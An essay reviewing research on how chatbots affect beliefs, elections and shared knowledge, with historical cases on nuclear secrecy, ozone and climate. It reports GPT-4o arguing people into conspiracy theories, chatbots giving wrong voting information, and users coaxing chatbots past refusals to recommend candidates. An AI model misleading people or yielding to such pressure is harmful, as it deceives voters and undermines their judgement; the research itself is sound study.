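AI is good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, but it can also talk people into them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

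| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Truth had no consistent advantage unless the model was instructed to be accurate. That instruction made the model much worse at promoting theories, most of which were false, but left it about as good at debunking them. Another model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a theory. When a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

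These safeguards work only if whoever runs the model wants them. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose persuasive replies, and it became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to spread a false story about the AI slowdown could use a model like this without a leading company's permission.

### Asking a chatbot

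Voters who ask a chatbot a question want the answer, so they are ready to believe a mistaken one. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to help decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026, and that one in seven were open to it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Americans who use chatbots to research minor races that newspapers barely cover and to check viral claims.

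Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven popular chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about when, where and how to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude got such questions wrong or gave outdated answers about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

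Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface meant for programmers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and got similar results, though that comparison was internal. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy is to show a banner that sends users to TurboVote, a voter information service. A banner could lead someone to the right deadline even when the chatbot's answer is wrong, but Prem and Kshirsagar didn't test how well such policies work.

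Other tests give very different figures. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, though it used its own AI model to grade them. States United Democracy Center found that the answers in its test were technically accurate but incomplete, and often didn't direct users to official sources. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* reports that in early 2024, experts and election officials rated more than half of five models' answers inaccurate. Chatbots have probably improved, but these tests can't show exactly how much because they used different questions and graders.

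If 5% of voters relied on a chatbot alone for the voting rules, and 5.9% of its answers were misleading, about 3 voters in 1,000 would get an answer that could stop them from voting. This would be a serious harm to those voters, but it would rarely change who wins unless the errors affected one side's voters much more than the other's.

Advice about whom to vote for is a bigger worry because its errors can all push voters toward the same parties, and correlated errors of this kind weaken Condorcet's theorem. Erikson reports that the Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before the 2025 parliamentary election and found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. A thousand people asking separately would each feel they had received personal advice, but the chatbots would have steered many of them to the same two parties.

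The companies' rules offer some protection, but users can easily get around them. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, all declined at first. Four then listed candidates who matched the user's politics after two or three prompts, including the excuse of being in a hurry. Campaigns have also begun to write web pages for chatbots to repeat, so an answer about a candidate may partly reflect who tried hardest to influence it.

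### The sceptics' case

Many researchers think people worry too much about AI and false information. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections, for which commentators had predicted a wave of AI deception, and concluded that AI's influence had been small compared with traditional influences. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, the Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Some people did use AI to deceive voters. For example, as many as 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But no such incident seems to have decided an election.

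The sceptics' main explanation is that demand matters more than supply. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, they argued that the internet already had far more false material than anyone would read. People who want it can find it without AI, and most others ignore it. Someone who reads ten articles a day will still read ten if forgers publish a hundred times as many fakes, and most of those ten will come from outlets the reader already knows.

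Exposure is also uneven. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) tracked American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. The people most likely to engage with these sources were older conservatives who followed politics closely. Many had probably made up their minds already, so false stories may do more to please such readers than to change their views.

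*Don't Panic (Yet)* adds that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool, that campaigns struggle to reach people who have so much else to watch and read, and that politicians' willingness to lie does more damage than AI. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a similar argument about newer AI. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce their habits more than change them.

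This argument is a strong case against the fear that fake articles and videos will overwhelm voters. It is weaker against the liar's dividend, because a liar benefits when people know that fakes exist, even if they never see one. It also applies poorly to chatbots, because people who ask them questions already want the answers.

The evidence from past elections is limited as well. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, by researchers who built an archive of political AI content, calls stories about the worst deepfakes overblown but also notes how little is known. Most reporting covers national politicians, while a fake might matter more in a local race, where few journalists could expose it.

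### Belief, trust and policy

For individual beliefs, a weaker version of the fear is justified. AI can talk people into false beliefs about as easily as out of them, but most of the change fades within months, and few people outside experiments may sit through the conversation. This supports the second premise only in part. AI makes falsehoods easier to produce and deliver, but it also lets anyone with a phone check claims that used to take hours to research. Relying on it may, however, weaken people's own ability to check.

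There is much less evidence that fakes are destroying trust in general. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, people trusted the media no less after a politician falsely called a story fake than after the politician said nothing. But trust was already low, at between 23% and 33% among people who saw no response, and the effect of one statement can't show what years of them would do. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories, the people it misled trusted AI more afterwards than before. If the public trusts a misleading source too much, that is a different problem from trusting nothing, and warnings about fakes might not help.

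The evidence is thinnest on policy, the subject of the third premise. Nobody has shown that a fake, a false denial or a persuasive chatbot changed a law on AI or any other dangerous technology. The closest case is Gabon, where, according to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

Whether chatbots could decide an election depends mostly on how many voters use them. If one in ten people who talk to a persuasive chatbot change their vote, a campaign that gets 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot moves 0.2% of the votes. That matters only in a very close race, and rival campaigns can run chatbots too. If half the electorate consults a few popular chatbots that all lean the same way, the same rate of persuasion moves 5% of the votes, enough to decide many elections. Ordinary chatbots aren't designed to win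 votes, so their effect per conversation should be smaller. They also don't all lean the same way at present. In Forum AI's test, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right. If all of a country's voters used the same chatbot, no other chatbot would offset its lean.

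## Reliance on AI and the stock of human knowledge

Suppose chatbots are unbiased and always tell the truth. A researcher for a member of the parliament debating the AI slowdown needs to know how a limit on computing power would affect a university in the member's district. Ten years ago, the researcher would have phoned engineers, learned how universities rent computing power, and written a briefing that other offices could reuse. Now an AI agent gives a correct answer about that one university in a minute. The member casts a better-informed vote than before, but nobody in the office has learned how computing power works, and other offices have no briefing to reuse.

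### One effort, two products

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both, because a perfect list of symptoms is little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so somebody has to keep renewing it.

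People renew the stock of human knowledge mostly as a by-product of solving their own problems. A programmer tracks down a rare bug to get a program working, but a written explanation of the fix may help thousands of others. The programmer gains almost nothing from helping them, so that benefit has little influence on how hard the programmer works. When AI fixes the bug, the programmer sensibly makes less effort, and the explanation is never written.

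The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's estimates, so higher is better. X is the precision of general knowledge, Y the precision of what a person knows about their own situation, A the precision of the AI's advice, and e the person's effort. The chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful is p, which is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4. In a simple version, where a decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough:

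- chance of a good decision = p(X) × p(Y)
- Y = b + e + A, where b is what people know about their situation without trying
- 1/(next period's X) = d + 1/(X + c × e), where d is how fast general knowledge dates and c is how much everyone's effort adds to it

Each person chooses the level of effort that maximizes the chance of a good decision minus the burden of that effort. People make more effort when X is higher, because the details of their own case are more useful if they understand the general picture. They make less effort when A is higher, because someone who already has good advice gains little from working out more.

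The table gives the long-run results for an invented community, with b = 0.5, c = 20, d = 0.1 and an effort cost of e²/2.

| Precision of AI advice (A) | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about the general picture | Right about own situation | Good decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 61% |
| 1 | 45% | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 22% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| 4 | 5% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
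| 8 | 0.3% | 49% | over 99% | 48% |

AI helps at first because people in this community used to know too little about their own situations. Once the advice is good, improving it further helps little, while general knowledge keeps shrinking. At A = 8, the advice is nearly perfect, yet people make worse decisions than they did with no AI. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because each person is better off using the AI, given what everyone else does.

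### The tipping point

General knowledge in the table shrinks but never vanishes. Whether it can vanish depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The elasticity in the table is 1. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that with an elasticity above 4, a community with very little general knowledge will lose what it has left.

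This happens because, when the stock of knowledge X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter of its previous level, but it cuts the effort people make to an eighth. Knowledge therefore falls further, and so does effort.

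A community that starts with enough general knowledge escapes this and settles at a high level. More accurate AI raises the amount of starting knowledge it needs, and beyond a certain accuracy no amount is enough. This is the "knowledge collapse" of the title. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) complain in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that within days social media had turned the result into a claim that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. Collapse follows from the theorem only if effort is elastic enough and AI is accurate enough.

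### Knowledge that AI makes

Kallel and El Louadi think the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use.

If the AI in the invented community also made discoveries at A = 8, adding about a sixth of what people contributed each period before AI, the chance of a good decision would be 90% instead of 48%. That is higher than in any row of the table.

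In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. The stock then can't fall to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it by discouraging human effort. But the amount AI adds may not stay fixed. If the improvements that make its advice more accurate also lead to more discoveries, the stock could grow even as people put in less effort.

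AI's recent mathematical discoveries are strong evidence on this point. The solution to a Millennium Prize problem that impressed Patel is general knowledge by any definition. Acemoglu and colleagues had allowed for something like it in February, when they wrote that AI could create real novelty where a computer can check the results, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. The discoveries fit this exception and show that it covers some of the hardest problems people have ever posed.

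Most of what a parliament needs to know can't be formally proved. A proof checker can't confirm, for example, how employers will respond to a limit on computing power, and AI agents did badly in Kapoor and colleagues' tests of open-ended research. Even where proof is possible, people have to know how to use the results. Engineers can use a theorem without following its proof, but they need training to choose which theorem applies. Fewer students may want that training if AI does the mathematics, so the stock of proofs could grow while the number of people able to use them shrinks.

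### Other objections

Whether knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, and nobody has measured this elasticity. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward leads people to make about a third less effort. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers and engineers would respond so sharply, because licences, liability and reputation keep them learning. A volunteer who answers strangers' questions online has none of these reasons to continue. I find their objection convincing against collapse but not against erosion, because knowledge shrinks in the table even with an elasticity of 1. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that received AI assistants at different times and counting what each contributes in public, though this would capture only the short-run response.

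The model also assumes that everyone is alike and decides for a single period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out older people who no longer learn for their own benefit but spend their effort passing on what they know. Anthropologists think grandmothers did this throughout human evolution, and senior doctors and engineers do it now. They would keep contributing even when AI gives the young good advice, so knowledge couldn't fall to zero as long as there were such people. But today's experts learned before AI could do the work for them, and if their juniors never learn to do it, the supply of experts will run out in a generation or so.

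Kallel and El Louadi think the record of earlier alarms should also lower our confidence in any new prediction of decline. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and critics said similar things about printing and the internet. But they think AI agents differ from writing and printing, which stored and spread people's reasoning, because agents can do the reasoning themselves. They also say the model leaves out new kinds of competence, such as skill at judging what an AI produces.

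### Making AI less accurate on purpose

The remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues propose could be wrong even if they are right about the danger. They propose that a regulator add random error to AI's personal advice. Where effort is highly elastic and the stock of knowledge is already low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt the stock, and then permanently cap the advice's accuracy at the best long-run level.

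The case for this policy depends on the model's use of long-run average welfare, which gives no weight to a moratorium of any finite length. This measure leaves out harm to people during the moratorium, such as a patient whose cancer goes undiagnosed.

The cap would also be hard to set. In the model's limiting case of a community that pools knowledge extremely well, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse, whenever collapse is a danger. In that case, a regulator who set the cap 25% too high would cause the collapse it was meant to prevent, and nobody knows the numbers needed to calculate the right cap. Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its product worse and that countries would struggle to verify each other's caps, although a profession could set rules for its own field.

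One better option is to improve how people pool what they learn, which always raises welfare in the model, with no loss of accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples, and acknowledges that other ways of reducing reliance may also work.

One option is to change how an AI helps. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints based on what teachers had written, which can be accurate and still leave students work to do, largely avoided the harm. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills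 in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) similarly notes that people accept wrong suggestions from AI until a deliberate interruption, such as a prompt to reflect, makes them more critical.

### An AI that learns from its own influence

General knowledge can also deteriorate when people keep contributing, if AI combines their contributions badly. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI that learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Everyone starts with one independent estimate of something, such as the risk of an AI accident, and no further evidence arrives. People and the AI then keep adjusting to each other:

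- a person's new belief = (1 − r) × the average belief of the people they listen to + r × the AI's answer
- the AI's new answer = s × its old answer + (1 − s) × a weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here r is how much the person relies on the AI, and s is how slowly the AI updates. All beliefs eventually converge on one number, which ideally would be the plain average of the original estimates, because that weights everyone's evidence equally.

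People miss this ideal even without AI. Suppose two-thirds of them belong to one group, and people in the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as people in different groups. The majority's evidence then determines 78% of the final belief instead of 67%, because its members keep hearing each other. The AI makes this distortion worse if both groups rely on it equally and it gives more than 80% of its training weight to the majority.

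Giving the minority extra weight can help. But in the case Acemoglu and colleagues study, where people rely only lightly on the AI, it helps only when segregation is moderate. The extra weight overcorrects when segregation is low, and when segregation is high, the two groups hear too little from each other to limit the AI's influence.

A fast-updating AI learns from beliefs that already reflect its previous answers, so it counts the same evidence repeatedly. Above a certain speed, practically no choice of training weights is reliably better than having no AI across the range of social networks and habits of use in the model. With slower updating, some choices are.

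Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones, and prove that replacing local systems with a global one makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. Suppose nurses have first-hand knowledge of hospital wards, and illustrators of the market for pictures. A local system for each topic can learn from the people who know it. A global system that gives nurses 70% of the weight on every topic will do well on wards and badly on pictures. Shifting weight to the illustrators would improve its beliefs about pictures but worsen those about wards.

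The comparison is set up in favour of the local systems, though, because each learns only from the informed group, while the global system must use the same weights for every topic. A real chatbot could give more weight to nurses on questions about wards and to illustrators on questions about pictures. Real nurses also keep seeing patients, so they can notice when the AI is wrong, whereas the people in the model never learn anything new. The theorem is therefore a better argument for keeping track of who has first-hand knowledge than for building many small chatbots. Even with well-chosen sources, a single dominant system would still spread correlated errors.

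### What people have stopped contributing

The clearest decline is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found about a quarter fewer questions in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar platforms and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. These comparisons help to rule out a general loss of interest in such sites. Posts received similar scores from other users before and after the release, which suggests that the decline was not limited to poor questions.

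However, programmers may still be solving and explaining the same problems in company chats and private documents. In that case the knowledge has moved to where the public can't read it, and researchers can't distinguish this from a loss of knowledge by counting public questions.

Acemoglu and colleagues report that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an article. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that page views by humans were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It had just improved its method for excluding bots, and it attributed the decline to social media as well as AI. Lower readership matters because Wikipedia recruits its volunteer editors from its readers, but a fall in page views doesn't show that articles have got worse.

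News sites depend on readers for money. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google visits that showed an AI summary and 15% of visits that didn't. Some of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries mostly for questions that a short answer can settle. The figures also cover all kinds of websites, not just news. But if the pattern holds for news, even an accurate summary of a newspaper's investigation could cost the paper income it needs to fund further investigations.

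### Similar ideas and weaker skills

AI can also narrow what people contribute. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories resembled each other more than the stories of unaided writers did. This is the same conflict between private and public benefit as in the model. All the ideas came from one AI, so the experiment may exaggerate the loss of variety when people use several.

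The economist Dani Rodrik also worries about the choice of questions. In *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, he regards choosing research questions as a scholar's main advantage and reports that AI tools already suggest what to study next. If thousands of economists accept similar suggestions, they could produce many correct papers about the same few topics.

Evidence on how AI use affects skill has improved. A much-cited survey by Michael Gerlich (2025) found that frequent AI users did worse on measures of critical thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is only an association, and that people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) addresses this with randomised trials, in which AI help made people give up more easily and perform worse when they had to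 work alone.

Experts may lose skills as well. In 2025 Polish researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it with those in the three months after. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result counts against Robbins's argument that seniority protects knowledge. But the study was not randomized, and other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. AI often helps doctors find more growths when it is available, so patients lose out only if it fails or its mistakes go unnoticed.

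### Whether decline prevents repair

The fourth premise of the argument about shared knowledge is that a shortfall in such knowledge also weakens a society's ability to fix the shortfall. Yang and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this, argue that persuasion, cognitive offloading (handing one's thinking to a machine) and feedback loops between people and AI systems probably amplify each other. For instance, someone who has stopped checking AI's answers is easier to mislead. If that person repeats a false claim online, the next AI model can learn it and repeat it to more people who have stopped checking.

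The evidence for persuasion, offloading and feedback loops is uneven. Persuasion works in experiments, but its effects mostly fade within months. The trials on skill provide evidence of offloading in particular tasks, but not yet in citizens' political judgement. On feedback loops, Yang and colleagues say that ideas are already becoming more alike, but they treat a split into groups with separate realities as only a possibility. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes reliance that affects a single belief from reliance that spreads to connected beliefs. Letting an AI choose a shop is harmless, but letting it decide whom to trust can be harmful because that choice affects many other beliefs.

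Even if the mechanisms do amplify each other, the decline may level off. Suppose that each loss of capacity causes a further loss half as large. An initial loss of 10% then leads to losses of 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total approaches 20%. The decline continues until little is left only if each loss causes another at least as large. Evidence that a loop exists therefore can't show whether a society will get somewhat worse at solving problems or lose the ability altogether. That depends on the loop's strength, which nobody has measured.

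The model by Acemoglu and colleagues contains one precise version of the fourth premise. If effort is highly elastic and general knowledge falls below a certain level, even a complete ban on AI advice won't restore it, because people no longer know enough to make learning worthwhile. However, the regulator in the model never loses competence, while Yang and colleagues are worried about real institutions, whose staff use the same chatbots as everybody else.

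So far people have been able to notice the damage. Researchers measured the fall on Stack Overflow within about two years, and economists have already proposed remedies, though no one has found a collapse. A few statisticians can detect a decline in millions of users, so the people who repair a problem don't have to be the ones who suffer from it. *AI for Epistemics* argues that feedback loops could also greatly improve public reasoning, for example if better tools for checking claims helped people build still better ones. *Beware Epistemic Collapse* responds to similar optimism by arguing that a good result is possible but would take far more work than most people assume.

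I think the fourth premise is plausible for institutions that stop measuring what their staff can do alone. The Polish clinics could discover the fall in detection because they still did some colonoscopies without AI and somebody recorded the results. A ministry that uses AI for every briefing has no such comparison. It could create one with little effort by choosing some analysts at random each month to assess a policy without AI, and checking whether they still catch the errors their predecessors caught.

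## What past technologies show

Most of the big decisions about AI lie ahead, so nobody can check yet whether better-informed societies would make them differently. Nuclear weapons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, fossil fuels and the COVID-19 pandemic have longer records. Researchers can use them to compare what people knew with what they decided, and to look for other explanations for the decisions.

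### Nuclear weapons: a warning in draft

In April 1952 the US State Department asked five consultants to look for a way out of the nuclear arms race. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the panel. It reported in January 1953, as Dwight Eisenhower became president. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) quotes its central estimate that the Soviet Union might need 15,000 bombs, or as few as 600, to destroy the American economy beyond recovery, and that it might have 600 within a few years. After that, building more American bombs would not make Americans much safer.

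Few people outside the government knew this, and many inside it didn't either. *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, by the blogger johnw, quotes the panel's call for "a policy of candor" towards the public and, at least equally, towards elected representatives and officials. Under this policy, the government would keep bomb designs secret but tell people roughly how many weapons each side had and would soon have.

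That July, Oppenheimer (1953) made the case publicly in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, without the figures, which were still secret. He thought secrecy was already causing mistakes among senior figures. Former president Truman had publicly doubted the evidence that the Soviet Union had the bomb, although officials had briefed him on it. An air-defence officer had said that protecting the country was not really the policy, because it would interfere with the ability to strike back. Oppenheimer argued that such mistakes happened because people can't think properly about facts they can't discuss. He added that no responsible member of the public offers an opinion on a subject when they believe somebody else knows the truth and they don't.

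He also answered two objections. The Soviets could already work out the basic numbers from published material, and he thought the world was safer if they knew them. Americans might despair or demand a preventive war, but he thought it more dangerous to stumble into a war without having faced the facts.

Knowledge of shared prospects was just as poor. Vannevar Bush, another panel member, had suggested offering Moscow a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. The ban would have needed no inspectors, because nobody could hide such an explosion. According to johnw, the Truman administration never made the offer. It tested its own device in November 1952, so nobody found out how Stalin would have responded.

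Eisenhower's staff turned the panel's advice into Operation Candor. *The Cabinet*, a magazine report from August 1953, describes seven planned broadcasts, one of which might have estimated the Soviet stockpile. But the planners also wanted to persuade the public. *Candor And Korea*, by the historian Ira Chernus, quotes a government committee that expected candour to "secure support of the American people for necessary governmental actions". Eisenhower wanted the public to accept higher taxes, and he and his secretary of state also hoped to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. People who learn facts selected to win their support may know more than before, but they are in a poor position to decide that the policy is wrong.

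C.D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, ran the project. He and others found the drafts too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb about 20 times as powerful as its first. Eisenhower proposed an international pool of nuclear material for civilian use that same month, Jackson (1955) recalled in *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*. The United States had far more material than the Soviet Union, so it could contribute to the pool and still stay ahead.

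By October, Jackson thought the speech needed to offer a hopeful "package" as well as discuss the bomb. The White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953) lists his three conditions for the proposal. The Soviets had to be able to accept it, their acceptance must not weaken the West, and their refusal had to put the moral blame for the arms race on them.

Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He said that the American nuclear stockpile had many times the explosive power of everything used in the Second World War, and that a surprise attack could do terrible damage to any country. But he didn't say how many bombs either side had or would soon have. The Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* credits him with putting the control of nuclear technology before the public, but he did so only in part. In February 1955, according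 to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 235th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he was still asking whether there was any good reason to keep quiet about fallout. Fallout from an American test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat almost a year earlier.

The hopeful part of the speech also didn't mention that reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Soviet officials raised this problem in 1954, asking how sharing reactors would limit the spread of weapons. The following year, at a conference meant to promote the programme, French scientists explained how to extract the plutonium. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* argues that such exchanges later helped India, Pakistan and other countries in their efforts to build nuclear weapons.

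The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 weapons in 1953 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Candour might have slowed this growth, but nobody tried it, and mutual fear can explain an arms race even between well-informed countries. The response to fallout offers some evidence that public knowledge can affect policy. Once people understood that tests were putting radioactive material into their children's milk, many protested, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty dealt with the danger the public had protested against, but the three countries kept testing underground and the arms race continued. The treaty also has other possible explanations, such as fear after the Cuban missile crisis and each side's ability to detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad.

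### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Refrigerators and spray cans used to contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases so stable that they seemed harmless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Albritton explains in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that one chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

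Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but Congress began hearings that year. In 1977 it allowed regulators to act against any substance they could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, and the government soon banned most CFC spray cans. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the science then became less certain. In 1982 a report from the National Academy of Sciences suggested the threat was smaller than researchers had thought.

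In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, by the chief American negotiator (Benedick 2005), says the scientists had hesitated to publish a finding so hard to believe. Satellites had also recorded the low ozone, but their software set the readings aside as errors because no model predicted them. Everyone who relied on those models shared the mistake, which a small team caught with its own instruments.

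EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits this discovery with spurring regulation. It surely made ozone harder to ignore, but Albritton reports that scientists kept it out of the formal case for a treaty because they hadn't agreed on the cause. Instead, they gave negotiators predictions of ozone loss under different policies. If CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, the ozone layer would lose about 10% on average in less than 75 years. If countries froze emissions, the average loss would be no more than about 2%, but it could reach 7% at the latitude of Oslo. Scientists also disagreed about the measurements. Some saw a decline that roughly fitted the theory, while others blamed volcanic dust and drifting satellite sensors.

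Governments agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had confirmed that the chemicals were thinning the ozone over most of the world's population. On 16 September 1987, they signed a treaty in Montreal to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, halve them by 1999 and review the limits as evidence came in. The same day, an American research plane flew from Chile into the ozone hole. C&EN (1988) reports that as ozone fell sharply, a reactive form of chlorine rose to about 500 times its normal level. Six months later, in March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*.

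The negotiators lacked proof, but they had shared knowledge. A joint assessment by about 150 scientists of various nationalities showed every delegation what each option was likely to do and where scientists still disagreed. This is close to what Goldhaber and Sourbut hope for, but among a much smaller group. Pielke reports that ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems in an American poll around the turn of 1988. Benedick thinks public education helped build political support. It may have done so mainly through Congress and the press. When opponents inside the administration suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead, the resulting ridicule helped lead President Reagan to back strong controls.

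A rival explanation is commercial interest. The American company Du Pont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1980 it had patented a process for making the leading substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered Du Pont a better market. European producers had more to lose. They worked so closely with their governments in lobbying against controls that Benedick's team came across an official European instruction on one company's letterhead.

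Du Pont's change of position in March 1988 helps to distinguish the effect of new evidence from that of commercial interest. According to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's paper, the company's chairman wrote to senators on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. On 24 March Du Pont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, and cited the new findings. The company had held the patents throughout, so they help explain why it could afford to change its mind, but not why it did so that month. The Senate's unanimous vote for the treaty on 14 March may also have persuaded the company that stricter rules were coming.

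Poorer countries objected over who should pay. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem". Because the objection was about money, governments could later address it by setting up a fund to help these countries switch to substitutes.

### Climate: agreement without matching action

In 1987, while preparing for Montreal, Benedick recommended a similar scientific body for the climate. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because it might give governments more control over the science, which environmental groups feared. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988. Its scientists review the published research, and governments approve the main summaries line by line. In 1995 the governments accepted that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Yet global carbon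 dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

ExxonMobil knew early how much the planet was likely to warm. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023), compared forecasts that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were statistically consistent with later warming. On average, they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade. Their average score was 72%, on a scale where a perfect forecast of the trend scores 100% and a forecast of no warming scores zero.

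Exxon's scientists did publish some of this work, and academic and government models gave similar results. But most people didn't know that an oil company's own researchers believed these forecasts. A warning from Exxon would have persuaded some people who distrusted environmentalists, because the company had so much to lose by giving it.

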